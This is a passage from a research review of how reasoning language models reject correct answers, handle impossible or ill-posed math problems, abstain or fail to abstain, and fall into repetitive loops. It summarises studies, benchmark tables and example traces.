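A wrong guess would do little damage if models reliably recognised sound working. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, tested whether they do by inserting correct solutions into reasoning traces. They used three open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and problems from AIME 2024. They split each trace wherever the model wrote "Wait" or "Alternatively". At each of these points, they added the full reference solution, worded as if the model had just written it, and let the model continue.

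The models often went on to write at length, doubting or discarding the solution. The researchers saw a clear switch to consistent acceptance only twice. On one hard problem, a model accepted the correct answer, 315, nearly 3,000 tokens after the solution appeared, and gave lack of time as its reason. This small, preliminary study of difficult problems gives no overall rate of rejection. The models also hadn't derived these solutions themselves, so rejecting one isn't quite the same as rejecting their own work.

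The insertion itself may have caused some of the doubt. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) finds that models express more doubt immediately after researchers alter a trace, even if the change is benign. The effect disappears within about five sentences, so it could account for an initial "wait" but is a poor explanation for thousands of tokens of hesitation.

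Evidence from inside smaller models suggests why a model may not accept a result even when it is correct. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on word problems that add two single-digit numbers. The models had to classify worked solutions as valid or invalid. Some solutions contained a wrong sum, such as 5 + 8 = 16, but gave the correct final answer of 13 apples. Others had the right sum but gave 16 apples as the final answer.

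The researchers traced the verdict largely to what they call consistency heads, parts of the attention mechanism that compare the digits of the sum with the digits of the final answer. This comparison fails if the same error appears in both places, for example when a solution says that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane therefore has 16 apples. With errors of this kind, Qwen-2.5-1.5B correctly judged only about 12 per cent of the test pairs, each made up of one faulty and one faultless solution, although all four models could compute the sums perfectly.

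The cause seems to be the order in which the layers process each token. The models checked for consistency in the middle layers, but the correct sum became readable only in higher ones. When the researchers copied activity from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back into layer 1, the model detected far more of the repeated errors. The models therefore used partly separate components to compute a sum and to validate it, and the validation didn't use the computed result.

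This experiment is only indirect evidence about false rejection because it shows models accepting wrong answers, but it shows that a model can compute a correct value without using it in its verdict. A model that bases its verdict on surface features could also judge a correct answer wrong, for example by rejecting a minus sign next to the word "chickens", but Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test this. A reasoning model that writes out its recalculation may partly avoid the problem, since every layer can then process the written result.

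### From a wrong guess to an impossible count

The first-guess account could extend to impossible counts if the expectation of a positive whole number acts like a guess. For the farmyard with 10 heads and 44 legs, the argument has five premises:

1. The model has an expectation about the answer before it does any working. Dang and colleagues tested this for letter counts, logic questions and competition problems.
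2. For a question about animals, the model expects a positive whole number. This is an inference from the training data and from the minus signs that base models leave out. Researchers could test it by sampling 64 direct answers to the puzzle and counting how many are negative.
3. A result that breaks the expectation leads to more rechecking. Dang and colleagues tested this for guesses at a particular answer. Its extension to a general rule about counts is an inference.
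4. Rechecking doesn't remove the conflict. This follows from the arithmetic, because every correct recalculation gives −2 again.
5. The expectation stays strong enough to cause another rejection each time. This is an inference, and the fading of first guesses counts against it.

For the third premise, *Value Leakage* (2026) offers a closer parallel than letter counting. It covers estimation questions where the model's values favour answers on one side of a threshold. Claude Opus 4.8's final answer crossed the threshold in 48 per cent of cases when its first written estimate was on the less preferred side, but in only 8 per cent when it was on the preferred side. The results also suggest that first estimates on the less preferred side lead to longer reasoning. A ban on negative counts also favours one side of a threshold, although it comes from a fact about animals rather than from the model's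 values.

That difference also bears on the fifth premise. DeepSeek-R1 could finish the "strawberry" question because its guess was false and repeated counting produced good evidence against it. But a farmyard really can't contain −2 chickens, so no amount of recalculation should weaken that expectation. The model may not need to retain a first guess, since it can apply the rule afresh whenever it writes "−2 chickens". To keep both the rule and the arithmetic, it has to drop the assumption that the problem has an answer.

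*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace that comes close to this situation. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was asked how many bandages a nurses' station had at the start of three days of use and deliveries. Its equations gave 19. It then objected that the nurses couldn't have used 38 bandages from a stock of 19, and concluded that the problem was flawed. But then it doubted its equations, set them up again, and kept returning to them and to the timing of the deliveries until it reached the cap of 16,384 tokens without giving a final answer. The loop was semantic rather than textual, since the wording changed as it went. The prompt had also asked the model to explain why 19 was incorrect, so the apparent impossibility was not its only reason to reject the result.

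## Why noticing a faulty problem does not end the reasoning

On the bandage problem, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote that the problem was flawed, then kept reasoning until it hit the cap. To handle an ill-posed problem well, a model has to detect the fault, commit to that judgement, and abstain from answering. It detects the fault when it writes in its trace that something is wrong with the question. It commits when it treats the matter as settled and stops looking for an answer. It abstains when its final reply tells the user that the problem has no proper answer or asks for what is missing.

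A model can detect that a problem is faulty without committing to that judgment, or commit to it without abstaining from an answer. Given a group of rabbits and chickens with 10 heads and 44 legs, it might write that ten such animals can't have 44 legs and then try new equations anyway, which is detection without commitment. It might also decide that "44" is a typing error for "34" and answer 7 rabbits and 3 chickens, in which case it has committed to the fault but hasn't abstained.

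### Judging a sentence and judging a problem

A model that didn't know that people come in whole numbers could never detect an impossible count. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems*, tested this knowledge separately from its use. They built the Unreasonable Math Problems benchmark by rewriting 150 GSM8K questions so that each contained one of five kinds of fault:

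- Undefined variables: the problem leaves out information that the solver needs.
- Illogical scenarios: the situation can't occur, as when a hamster gives birth to kittens.
- Incorrect assumptions: the problem relies on bad mathematics, such as division by zero, or on fractional or negative amounts of things that only come whole.
- Misinterpreted units: the problem uses a unit wrongly, such as grams for a length.
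- Inconsistent conditions: the problem contradicts itself, for example by giving a group both ten and twenty members.

Impossible counts mostly fall under incorrect assumptions, although the farmyard with 44 legs could also count as inconsistent.

The researchers first showed the models bare statements containing incorrect assumptions or unit errors, 30 of each. They then gave the models the full problems, once with an ordinary step-by-step prompt and once with an instruction to examine the question critically before calculating. The table shows the percentage of faults that each model recognised.

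| Model | Bare statements, incorrect assumptions | Bare statements, unit errors | Full problems, ordinary prompt | Full problems, critical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 74.6 | 94.6 |
| Qwen-Max | 100.0 | 96.6 | 70.6 | 94.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 93.3 | 100.0 | 32.6 | 88.0 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 83.3 | 83.3 | 10.8 | 34.0 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 80.0 | 76.6 | 22.6 | 38.6 |

The gap between statements and problems exists partly because the problems are harder. They cover all five kinds of fault, and the researchers edited out giveaways such as "-3 people". The two prompts are easier to compare because they were used on the same problems. GPT-3.5 recognised 32.6 per cent of the faults with one prompt and 88.0 per cent with the other, so it could recognise most of them but usually didn't until it was prompted to look for them.

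The critical prompt also led the models to report more faults that weren't there. Ma and colleagues give F1 scores, which combine the faults a model catches with its false alarms on the 150 original questions. If F1 is defined in the usual way, GPT-3.5's scores imply about 3 false alarms with the ordinary prompt and about 70 with the critical one. GPT-4's scores imply roughly 7 and 16.

The benchmark has since grown to 1,129 pairs of problems, some of them from mathematics competitions. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on it and used DeepSeek-V3 to mark the replies. A reply earned one point for identifying and explaining the main fault and proposing a valid fix, and half a point for a vague or partial diagnosis. The average score was 0.61 for GPT-4o, 0.82 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.89 for the reasoning version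 of xAI's Grok 3. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model, solved 89 per cent of the original problems but scored only 0.27 on the faulty ones. The averages hardly changed when the researchers counted only problems whose original version the model could solve, so a lack of mathematical skill doesn't explain the missed faults.

They also repeated the test of bare statements using phrases such as "there are 2.5 people". General-purpose and reasoning models mostly did well, while several mathematics models did noticeably worse.

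Reasoning models were better at detecting faults, but they also wrote much more about them. Phrases such as "rethink" and "I misunderstood" became far more common in their replies to faulty problems, which didn't happen with the other kinds of model. The reasoning models' wording also became more repetitive, partly because their replies were longer.

### Models that reach an impossible value

The 2026 paper opens with an example similar to the −2 chickens problem. Zaid earns $6,000 and spends two-thirds of it on rent, leaving $2,000. He donates three-quarters of that, leaving $500, then gives his daughter $700, which leaves −$200. One model simply answers −$200. A reasoning model's reply contains the start of a calculation, an apology for a mistake, another attempt, a double-check and a second apology, and the illustration omits 14,188 tokens of it.

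This looks very much like a loop set off by a correct negative value, but it is one chosen example, and Ma and colleagues don't say which model produced it. The value also isn't strictly impossible, since Zaid could have overspent by $200.

*DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. Its 150 prompts look complicated but need only a short reply. Some contain faults, such as arithmetic that leads to a fraction of a person. For the 25 mathematics prompts, a reply counts as correct only if it recognises that the problem is unanswerable, inconsistent or a trick. The researchers compared replies of up to 1,000 tokens, with and without instructions on how to behave, such as abstaining when necessary.

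| Model | Correct without instructions | Correct with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 76% |
| Claude 3.7, thinking mode | 0% | 4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0% | 0% |

Because the limit is so tight, a score of zero may mean that the model was still reasoning, not that it had missed the fault. DeepSeek-R1's score rose to 76 per cent when the instructions allowed it to abstain, which suggests that it could then recognise most of these faults quickly. The instructions barely changed the other two reasoning models' scores. The set has 25 prompts, so each is worth four percentage points. It mixes impossible results with other arithmetic tricks, so it gives no separate rate for impossible counts. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human labels about 85 per cent of the time.

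Stopping early isn't always right. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reruns GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 GSM8K variants with new names and numbers, on 20 open models, mainly to check whether the drops in accuracy reported earlier were statistically sound. It also reproduces two replies in which small, ordinary models reach an impossible value and comment on it.

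In one problem, a conference starts with 29 engineers and 15 artists. A quarter of the 44 people leave, 27 engineers stay, and the question is how many artists remain. Eleven people leave, two of them engineers, so nine artists leave and six remain. Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead subtracted the 27 engineers who stayed from the 11 people who left, wrote the result as 16, and got 15 − 16 = −1 artists. Its response described this as impossible, attributed it to an error in the question, and gave the answer as unknown.

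In one word problem, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings her total to 238 toys. Mistral-7B-Instruct added the first three numbers to get 158 instead of 148, then subtracted 238 from 158 and got −80. Its response attributed the negative result to a fault in the problem, although the problem has a valid answer of 90 bouncy balls.

Both models mistook an error in their own working for a fault in the problem and abstained within a few lines. One careful recheck could have corrected either answer. Długosz and colleagues give these replies as illustrations, without counting how often they occur, but they are enough to show the danger of telling a model to abstain at the first impossible value. On tests where nearly all the problems are sound, such a rule would mostly make models abstain after slips they could have corrected.

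### Early suspicion and late answers

Problems with missing information provide the best measurements of the gap between detection and abstention. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define them exactly. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow logically from the premises P, and let P′ be the same premises with one taken away. The result is a missing-premise problem if

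|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

The full problem has exactly one answer, but removing a premise leaves it without a unique one. In the farmyard problem with 44 legs, by contrast, the premises do imply a value, but it can't be true. A model given a problem with a missing premise has no such value to reject, so the study is evidence about a kind of loop closely related to the ones discussed here.

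The researchers made four sets of problems:

- 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as the value of ln(a + b)
- 300 SVAMP problems with mismatched questions, such as a story about Paco's cookies that ends by asking how many pencils someone has
- 582 GSM8K problems with one number removed
- 58 harder problems from MATH-500 with one condition removed

GPT-4o judged the replies. It counted a reply as an abstention if the model identified the missing premise and either declined to answer or asked for more information. The table gives average reply lengths and abstention rates for the GSM8K problems.

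| Model | Tokens, sound problems | Tokens, missing number | Abstained when a number was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 1,896 | 4,780 | 10.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 used 16 times as many tokens as GPT-4o on the faulty problems and abstained about a third as often. GPT-4o also did poorly, failing to abstain more than half the time.

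DeepSeek-R1 had usually detected the fault. Fan and colleagues split each trace into steps at the paragraph breaks and used GPT-4o to find doubts about whether the problem was solvable. DeepSeek-R1's traces contained such a doubt in 95.5 per cent of runs, on average at the second step of about 54. It abstained in 16.5 per cent of runs, so at least 79 per cent contained a doubt but didn't end in abstention. On the formulas, every trace from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B contained a doubt, but DeepSeek-R1 abstained in only 6 per cent of runs and QwQ-32B never abstained.

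A passing remark that something might be missing counts as a doubt. These figures show that the models noticed a fault, often tentatively, but didn't commit to that judgment. They aren't evidence that the models had worked out that the problem was unsolvable and then ignored it.

The extra text consisted largely of guesses about what the question meant. Words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" rose from 4.3 to 44.7 per reply in DeepSeek-R1's output, and "alternatively" from 1.7 to 16.9. The word "check" rose only from 2.5 to 3.8. With no result to test, the model kept proposing new interpretations. A model that has already derived −2 may spend more of its text rechecking the arithmetic, but this study can't show whether it does.

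The models abstained more often when the fault was more obvious. On the mismatched questions, DeepSeek-R1 abstained 84.3 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 96.3 per cent, although DeepSeek-R1 used 1,996 tokens on average and GPT-4o only 122. On the MATH-500 problems, DeepSeek-R1 abstained 3.8 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 15.4 per cent.

These results seem to conflict with those from the Unreasonable Math Problems, where DeepSeek-R1 did better than GPT-4o. Marking may be one reason, because a reply that names the fault, assumes a value for the missing number and then answers could earn credit from Ma and colleagues without counting as an abstention for Fan and colleagues. The faults also differ, as only about 15 per cent of the GSM8K-based problems in the newer benchmark lack information, and many of the others contain an impossibility or a contradiction. Longer working can expose a contradiction,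 but when a number is missing it only gives the model more opportunities to invent one. If that is right, reasoning models should detect impossible counts fairly well and have more difficulty responding to them appropriately.

### When a wrong guess costs no more than abstaining

The usual explanation for this reluctance is that training rewards answers and seldom rewards abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If a model has a probability p of guessing the reference answer, guessing has an expected reward of p and abstaining earns 0, so guessing never does worse on average, however small p is.

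Under the group comparison that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, an abstention also scores the same as a wrong answer. Adding ill-posed problems wouldn't help unless the marking program counted abstention as correct. Otherwise, all 16 attempts at such a problem would earn 0, none would differ from the average, and the model would learn nothing from them.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the replies are long because reward training does too little to limit length, and that other models pick up the habit by imitation. To test whether imitation can spread it, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to the undefined formulas. On GSM8K problems with a missing number, its abstention rate fell from 34.0 to 5.2 per cent and its average reply grew from 262 to 2,447 tokens. Replies to sound problems also grew, from 272 to 1,838 tokens, while accuracy fell from 91.9 to 90.7 per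 cent. The habit spreads easily, but this experiment doesn't show how DeepSeek-R1 acquired it.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) cites earlier findings that intensive training for reasoning can weaken a model's ability to abstain. Such training does not always have this effect, though. In the study by Fan and colleagues, o1 abstained more often than GPT-4o on three of the four sets of problems and about as often on the other.

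Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, tested the explanation more directly by changing the reward. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The puzzle gets harder as more numbers are given. These puzzles are well-posed but too hard for the model, so a refusal means "I can't solve this".

They first tested five models newer than those in the missing-premise study, including Qwen3-235B, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.2. Without special instructions, the models almost never refused, however hard the puzzle, and only DeepSeek-V3.2 showed any doubt, in under 1 per cent of cases. When instructed to admit failure, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 sometimes refused, but gpt-oss-120b never did. So the reluctance to refuse wasn't limited to the models of early 2025, at least on this task.

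The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B in several ways. The last column of the table shows the share of unsolved puzzles for which the model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing.

| Training | Solved | Refused | Wrong answers among failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.7% | 13.9% | 65.5% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 64.1% | 0.3% | 99.0% |
| Correct +1, refusal 0, wrong −1 | 62.7% | 0.5% | 99.0% |
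| Same rewards, plus converted failures | 61.0% | 37.2% | 7.0% |

Rewarding only correct answers almost eliminated refusals, as the explanation predicts. The three-level reward should have made the model refuse any puzzle it would probably get wrong. If a guess has probability p of being correct, its expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative when p is less than one half. On its own, this reward made no difference to Qwen3-8B. On the larger Qwen3-14B, it cut wrong answers from 78.6 to 23.0 per cent of failures.

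Guan and colleagues argue that models refuse too rarely for the reward to make refusal more common. If all 16 attempts at a puzzle are wrong answers, they all score −1, and there is no higher-scoring refusal to reinforce. If even a few of the 16 are refusals, those score above the group average and become more probable. Rarity can't be the full explanation, though, because the smaller model refused more often than the larger one before training (13.9 against 7.9 per cent).

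To create examples of refusals, they took each failed attempt, removed the final answer, and added an admission of failure with a short summary of what the model had tried. Training on these converted attempts alongside the originals reduced wrong answers to 7.0 per cent of failures in Qwen3-8B and 1.0 per cent in Qwen3-14B. Accuracy changed little in the smaller model and rose slightly in the larger one. Some of the effect carried over to Sudoku, which the models hadn't trained on. Qwen3-8B's wrong answers on Sudoku fell from 89.4 to 43.0 per cent of failures, and it solved about as many puzzles as before.

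Models can also learn to refuse too often. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate a fixed collection of correct solutions and refusals, it refused 95 per cent of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none.

This is good evidence that rewards affect whether a model gives up, but it doesn't show how well that training would transfer to problems with impossible counts. In one example, the trained model stopped and reported that it had found no expression equal to 151, although one exists. That was a reasonable report of its own failure. A model that has derived −2 chickens could report more, because its working proves that no such flock exists. If it had learned only to report that it couldn't find an answer, it would stop, but the user wouldn't learn that the problem was faulty.

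### Turning an exhausted budget into an abstention

Software around the model can also end the run. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes this for agents, programs that call a language model repeatedly and let it use tools. In ReAct, a common agent design, the model alternates between writing a thought and taking an action, such as a search, until it signals that it has finished. If it never does, only an outside limit stops it, and the user gets no explanation.

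VReAct puts checks outside the model and allows each check a fixed number of rejections. A controller written in ordinary code enforces the verdicts. When a check has used up its rejections, the controller abstains and reports the level of the task at which checking failed. Whatever the model does, the program can therefore end only with an accepted answer or an abstention and a reason.

A small pilot tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on five questions that each required four linked look-ups. Two versions without the checks answered none of them. The version capped at 12 steps hit the cap on every run, and the uncapped version repeated the same tool call until the provider's token limit ended each run. A version with the checks answered four questions correctly and abstained on the other, and the researchers got identical results when they ran it again.

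The checks may not fully explain the success. The successful version also had a guard that blocked identical repeated actions, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this alone might have prevented the endless repetition. A version that added a planning stage produced an answer in only one run in ten. The pilot also involved no arithmetic.

Still, the design is easy to apply to the farmyard problem. A check could require both counts to be non-negative whole numbers and allow three rejections. The model would submit −2 chickens three times, and the controller would then abstain and report which check failed. This would end the loop without showing whether the problem was faulty or the model had made a mistake. The check would also reject a legitimate negative balance of sheep, and the model couldn't overrule it.

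Recording the rejected values would make the abstention more informative. Readers could see whether the same value, such as −2, kept recurring or whether the attempts produced three different values, which would suggest unreliable working. VReAct's full design includes a similar log of which check rejected a result, why, and what the next attempt changed, so that the controller can treat repetition as a reason to stop. Afoud and Wu have specified this log but haven't built it yet.

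## How repeated checks become a loop

A model that wrongly rejects a sound answer at one check can still accept it at the next. Suppose each check has a 30 per cent chance of a false rejection, whatever happened at the earlier ones. The probability of ten false rejections in a row is then

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000059

or about 6 in a million. On average, the model would reject the answer only 0.43 times before accepting it. Checks of this kind can't explain loops that occur in several per cent of runs, so the rejections must depend on one another.

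Rejections could repeat because of the problem itself. If a model always rejects its answer on 30 per cent of problems and never on the rest, the probability of ten rejections in a row is 30 per cent, the same as the probability of one. The farmyard with −2 chickens might be a problem of this kind. Alternatively, each rejection could make the next more likely. If the first check has a 30 per cent chance of rejecting the answer, and every check after a rejection has a 90 per cent chance, the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.3 × 0.9⁹, or about 12 per cent.

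### Repeated words, repeated reasoning and slow progress

A textual loop repeats the same words or digits, while a semantic loop repeats the same reasoning in different words. A long trace may contain neither, for example when the model works through forty cases one at a time. Repeated digits can also be correct. The decimal expansion of 1 ÷ 193 repeats every 192 digits, so a correct answer to 250 places ends with the same 58 digits it began with.

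Zhang and colleagues therefore call a run a persistent loop only if its wording keeps recurring and it reaches the cap. A repeated equation followed by a normal ending doesn't count. They use a separate label for runs in which the model keeps reconsidering without repeating its wording.

A search for repeated text can miss semantic loops, in which a model keeps returning to the same step in slightly different words. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, ran Qwen3-0.6B, a very small reasoning model, on 18 GSM8K problems with a budget of 1,024 tokens. At a setting that made the model's output fairly predictable, 13 of the 18 runs used up the budget in semantic loops, and none of them contained an exact loop.

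### An easy step back and a hard step forward

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of why reasoning models loop. They count a response as looping if any 30-token string appears in it at least 20 times, so they detect only loops that repeat the same text word for word. They ran nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025, with a cap of about 30,000 tokens.

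For each problem, the researchers sampled 20 responses at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how often the software picks a less probable token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding.

At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 per cent of its responses. It had been trained on the traces of a larger model, QwQ-32B, which looped in only 4 per cent. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly wouldn't loop much more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. The student also looped more on harder problems. At temperature 0, it looped in 51 per cent of responses to the hardest third of problems and 13 per cent of responses to the easiest third, as ranked by its accuracy at temperature 0.8.

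Two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning model were exceptions and looped more on easy problems. They often started looping after they had found and presented the answer, repeating that they would produce it in plain text.

To explain how errors in learning cause loops, Pipis and colleagues consider a point in a trace where the teacher can either step back or move forward. Stepping back, for example by restating a fact or starting again, is easy to learn because it looks much the same in every problem. Moving forward is hard to learn because the right step depends on the problem. Suppose the teacher steps back with probability p, and the student can't tell which of n forward steps is right. The student learns to predict the teacher's text, so it chooses its probabilities q to maximize

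p log q₀ + ((1 − p)/n) (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

where q₀ is the probability of stepping back and q₁ to qₙ are those of the forward steps. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the best choice is

q₀ = p
q₁ = … = qₙ = (1 − p)/n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher moves forward 70 per cent of the time. The student divides that 70 per cent among five forward steps, giving each a probability of 0.14. Stepping back has a probability of 0.3, making it the most probable single step, so under greedy decoding the student always steps back. The same happens whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p, which means three or more indistinguishable steps when p = 0.3.

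The researchers tested this on a maze with a start, a junction and five paths, one of which led to the goal. They trained a small model on walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the model often shuttled between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5 per cent of mazes, whereas picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20 per cent. With shorter paths, which made the correct turn easier to learn, it reached the goal almost every time and didn't loop.

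The same account could apply to a model that has derived −2 chickens. "Let me check that again" is an easy continuation because it fits after any calculation. Explaining what is wrong with the problem is harder because the explanation differs for each problem. Rechecking could then be the most probable next step even if most training traces moved on at such points. This extends the argument of Pipis and colleagues, who did not test ill-posed problems.

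### The same mistake after every restart

In another kind of loop, the model moves forward but makes the same mistake each time. Pipis and colleagues show this with OpenThinker3-1.5B on an AIME problem where the task is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22.

The model correctly derives that the four digits in odd positions must sum to 18, as must the four in even positions. It then sets aside the last digit, which is in an even position, but still requires the other three even-position digits to sum to 18. That would make the last digit 0, which isn't available. The model detects the contradiction, starts again, correctly derives 18 and makes the same mistake. It does this about five more times.

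Unlike −2 chickens, this impossible value came from an actual mistake, so the work did need checking. Rechecking didn't help because the model kept making the same mistake. As in the earlier calculation with s close to 1, another matching result provided almost no new information.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a version of the maze where the training walks took one of the five paths at random. A perfect model would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model gave some paths slightly higher probabilities than others, and these tended to be the same paths each time it returned to the junction. Its first choice was the same on 80 per cent of consecutive visits.

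The model's second choice stayed the same on 60 per cent of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never took it, so the model wasn't only copying its earlier choices. These small, persistent preferences were enough to cause loops. Under greedy decoding, the model reached the goal in 44 per cent of mazes and visited its most-used path about 12 times on average. At every higher temperature tested, it reached the goal about 99 per cent of the time.

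Changing the training walks also solved the problem. When the walks were slightly more likely to take untried paths, the model reached the goal every time under greedy decoding and never repeated a path.

### How repetition feeds itself

The text of a loop can also make further looping more likely. The researchers let QwQ-32B take over from its student at the first contradiction in the divisibility problem. In all five greedy continuations, it found the mistake and reached the correct answer. They then let it take over later in the same trace, where the student had already found all three sets of three digits that add up to 17 but kept writing them out. QwQ-32B got stuck in the same loop in all five greedy continuations. The two points in the trace differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a long stretch of confused text can make even a stronger model loop.

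In both student traces the researchers examined closely, the probability of the most likely next token rose towards 1 after the final loop began. They reproduced this in the maze by making 1 per cent of the training walks loop along a single wrong path. The average probability of the most-used path then rose from 0.21 on the model's first visit to the junction to 0.80 on its tenth.

Farid measured the same effect in GPT-2, an older model that doesn't write reasoning traces. At the weakest point of each repetition, Farid compared the score of the token that would continue the loop with the score of its closest competitor. At the median gap and temperature 1, the repeating token was about 1.4 times as probable as the competitor in the second repetition and about ten times as probable by the sixth. The gap widened in all 36 loops that could be compared. When the gap widens like this, the chance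 of another repetition doesn't stay at the fixed 30 per cent used in the opening calculation.

### LoopBench and its two kinds of loop

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a test designed to provoke loops. GPT-5 wrote its 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three of the tasks require long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method, a way of finding roots by repeated approximation. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, routes through grids, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

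The researchers count a repeating block of digits as a numerical loop if it runs to more than 500 tokens, and a block of sentences that keeps recurring as a statement loop. The table shows how often each occurred in some of the models they tested. The open models ran at temperature 0.6 and the commercial ones at their default settings.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
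| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 19.0% | 0.8% | 19.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 11.0% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking mode | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking mode | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model. Statement loops occurred mainly in open reasoning models, at rates of 4 to 45 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent in open models without reasoning training and 0.3 to 4.9 per cent in the thinking modes of commercial models. With the same settings, no model looped on more than 10 per cent of AIME 2025 problems, so LoopBench rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The commercial models also date from 2025.

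Some numerical loops may be correct answers. Duan and colleagues chose the 500-token threshold because no problem was supposed to need more than 500 digits, but one of their sample problems is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so all 700 decimals are zeros. A model that wrote them all, with one token per digit, would count as looping.

Other sample problems are ill-posed. One asks for a route through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9). Each move changes the sum of the coordinates by 1, and the rules forbid every point whose sum is divisible by 3, except the start and the goal. Any route must pass through a point whose sum is 3, so no valid route exists.

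In another problem, sixteen logicians stand in a grid where every row of numbers adds up to 50. Each can see the other three numbers in their row, so each could work out their own at once, yet they all say for 35 rounds that they don't know it. Loop rates for such problems would help show how models handle questions without proper answers, but Duan and colleagues don't report them separately.

### Correct conclusions that turn into loops

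Three of the traces that Duan and colleagues reproduce contain a correct conclusion that the model then doubts until its text repeats.

In one puzzle, Qwen3-32B had to work out which of twelve people were telling the truth. It found two correct answers, one with five truth-tellers and one with four. It then reasoned that such puzzles usually have a single solution, concluded that it must have made a mistake, and searched for the mistake until it began repeating the same paragraph.

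R1-Distill-Qwen-32B attempted a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which the first two discs could each move only once. This is impossible, because the smaller disc has to move out of the larger one's way and then move again to rejoin it. The model wrote that the problem might be impossible as stated, but that it might be missing an insight, since it had been asked to move the discs. It then repeated this reasoning almost word for word.

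MiMo-V2-Flash, a model from Xiaomi, was calculating the shortest route through a three-dimensional grid. It reached the correct length, 21 steps, but then counted 19 when it divided the route differently. It kept recounting and writing "Wait, I'm wrong."

In these traces, false rejections became textual loops, although none involves an impossible count. In the first two, the model kept treating the problem as having a single proper answer. The same assumption would make it keep rejecting an answer of −2 chickens. The researchers chose the traces as illustrations, so they don't show how common such loops are.

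### From the same reasoning to the same words

Statement loops usually begin before the wording repeats. Duan and colleagues averaged the model's internal activity over each sentence, then sorted the sentences of a trace into 200 groups with similar activity. In looping runs, the trace began to cycle through the same few groups (a semantic loop) before its wording began to repeat (a textual loop).

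The sentences in these groups often contained words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe", which appear at points where the model could continue in many ways. The researchers compared 50 looping runs with 50 others and found that these words were most frequent, and received the largest share of the model's attention, just before the text began to repeat.

Duan and colleagues conclude that words such as "wait" help trigger the loop. The comparison can't establish this, since a model stuck for some other reason would also write "wait" more often. A conflict with its first guess, for example, could cause both the doubt and the loop.

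Once the wording repeats, attention helps keep the loop going. The models attended mainly to the beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. In a loop, those recent tokens contain the previous repetitions rather than new work, which makes the same continuation more likely. The model's uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero, and its internal activity at a given word became nearly identical across repetitions. By then, the loop may no longer depend on the original reason for doubt.

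### Detecting a loop before it starts

The delay between the semantic and the textual loop gives software time to intervene. Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to give each sentence a score x, which is higher when the model's internal activity resembles a loop. Their detector then keeps a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

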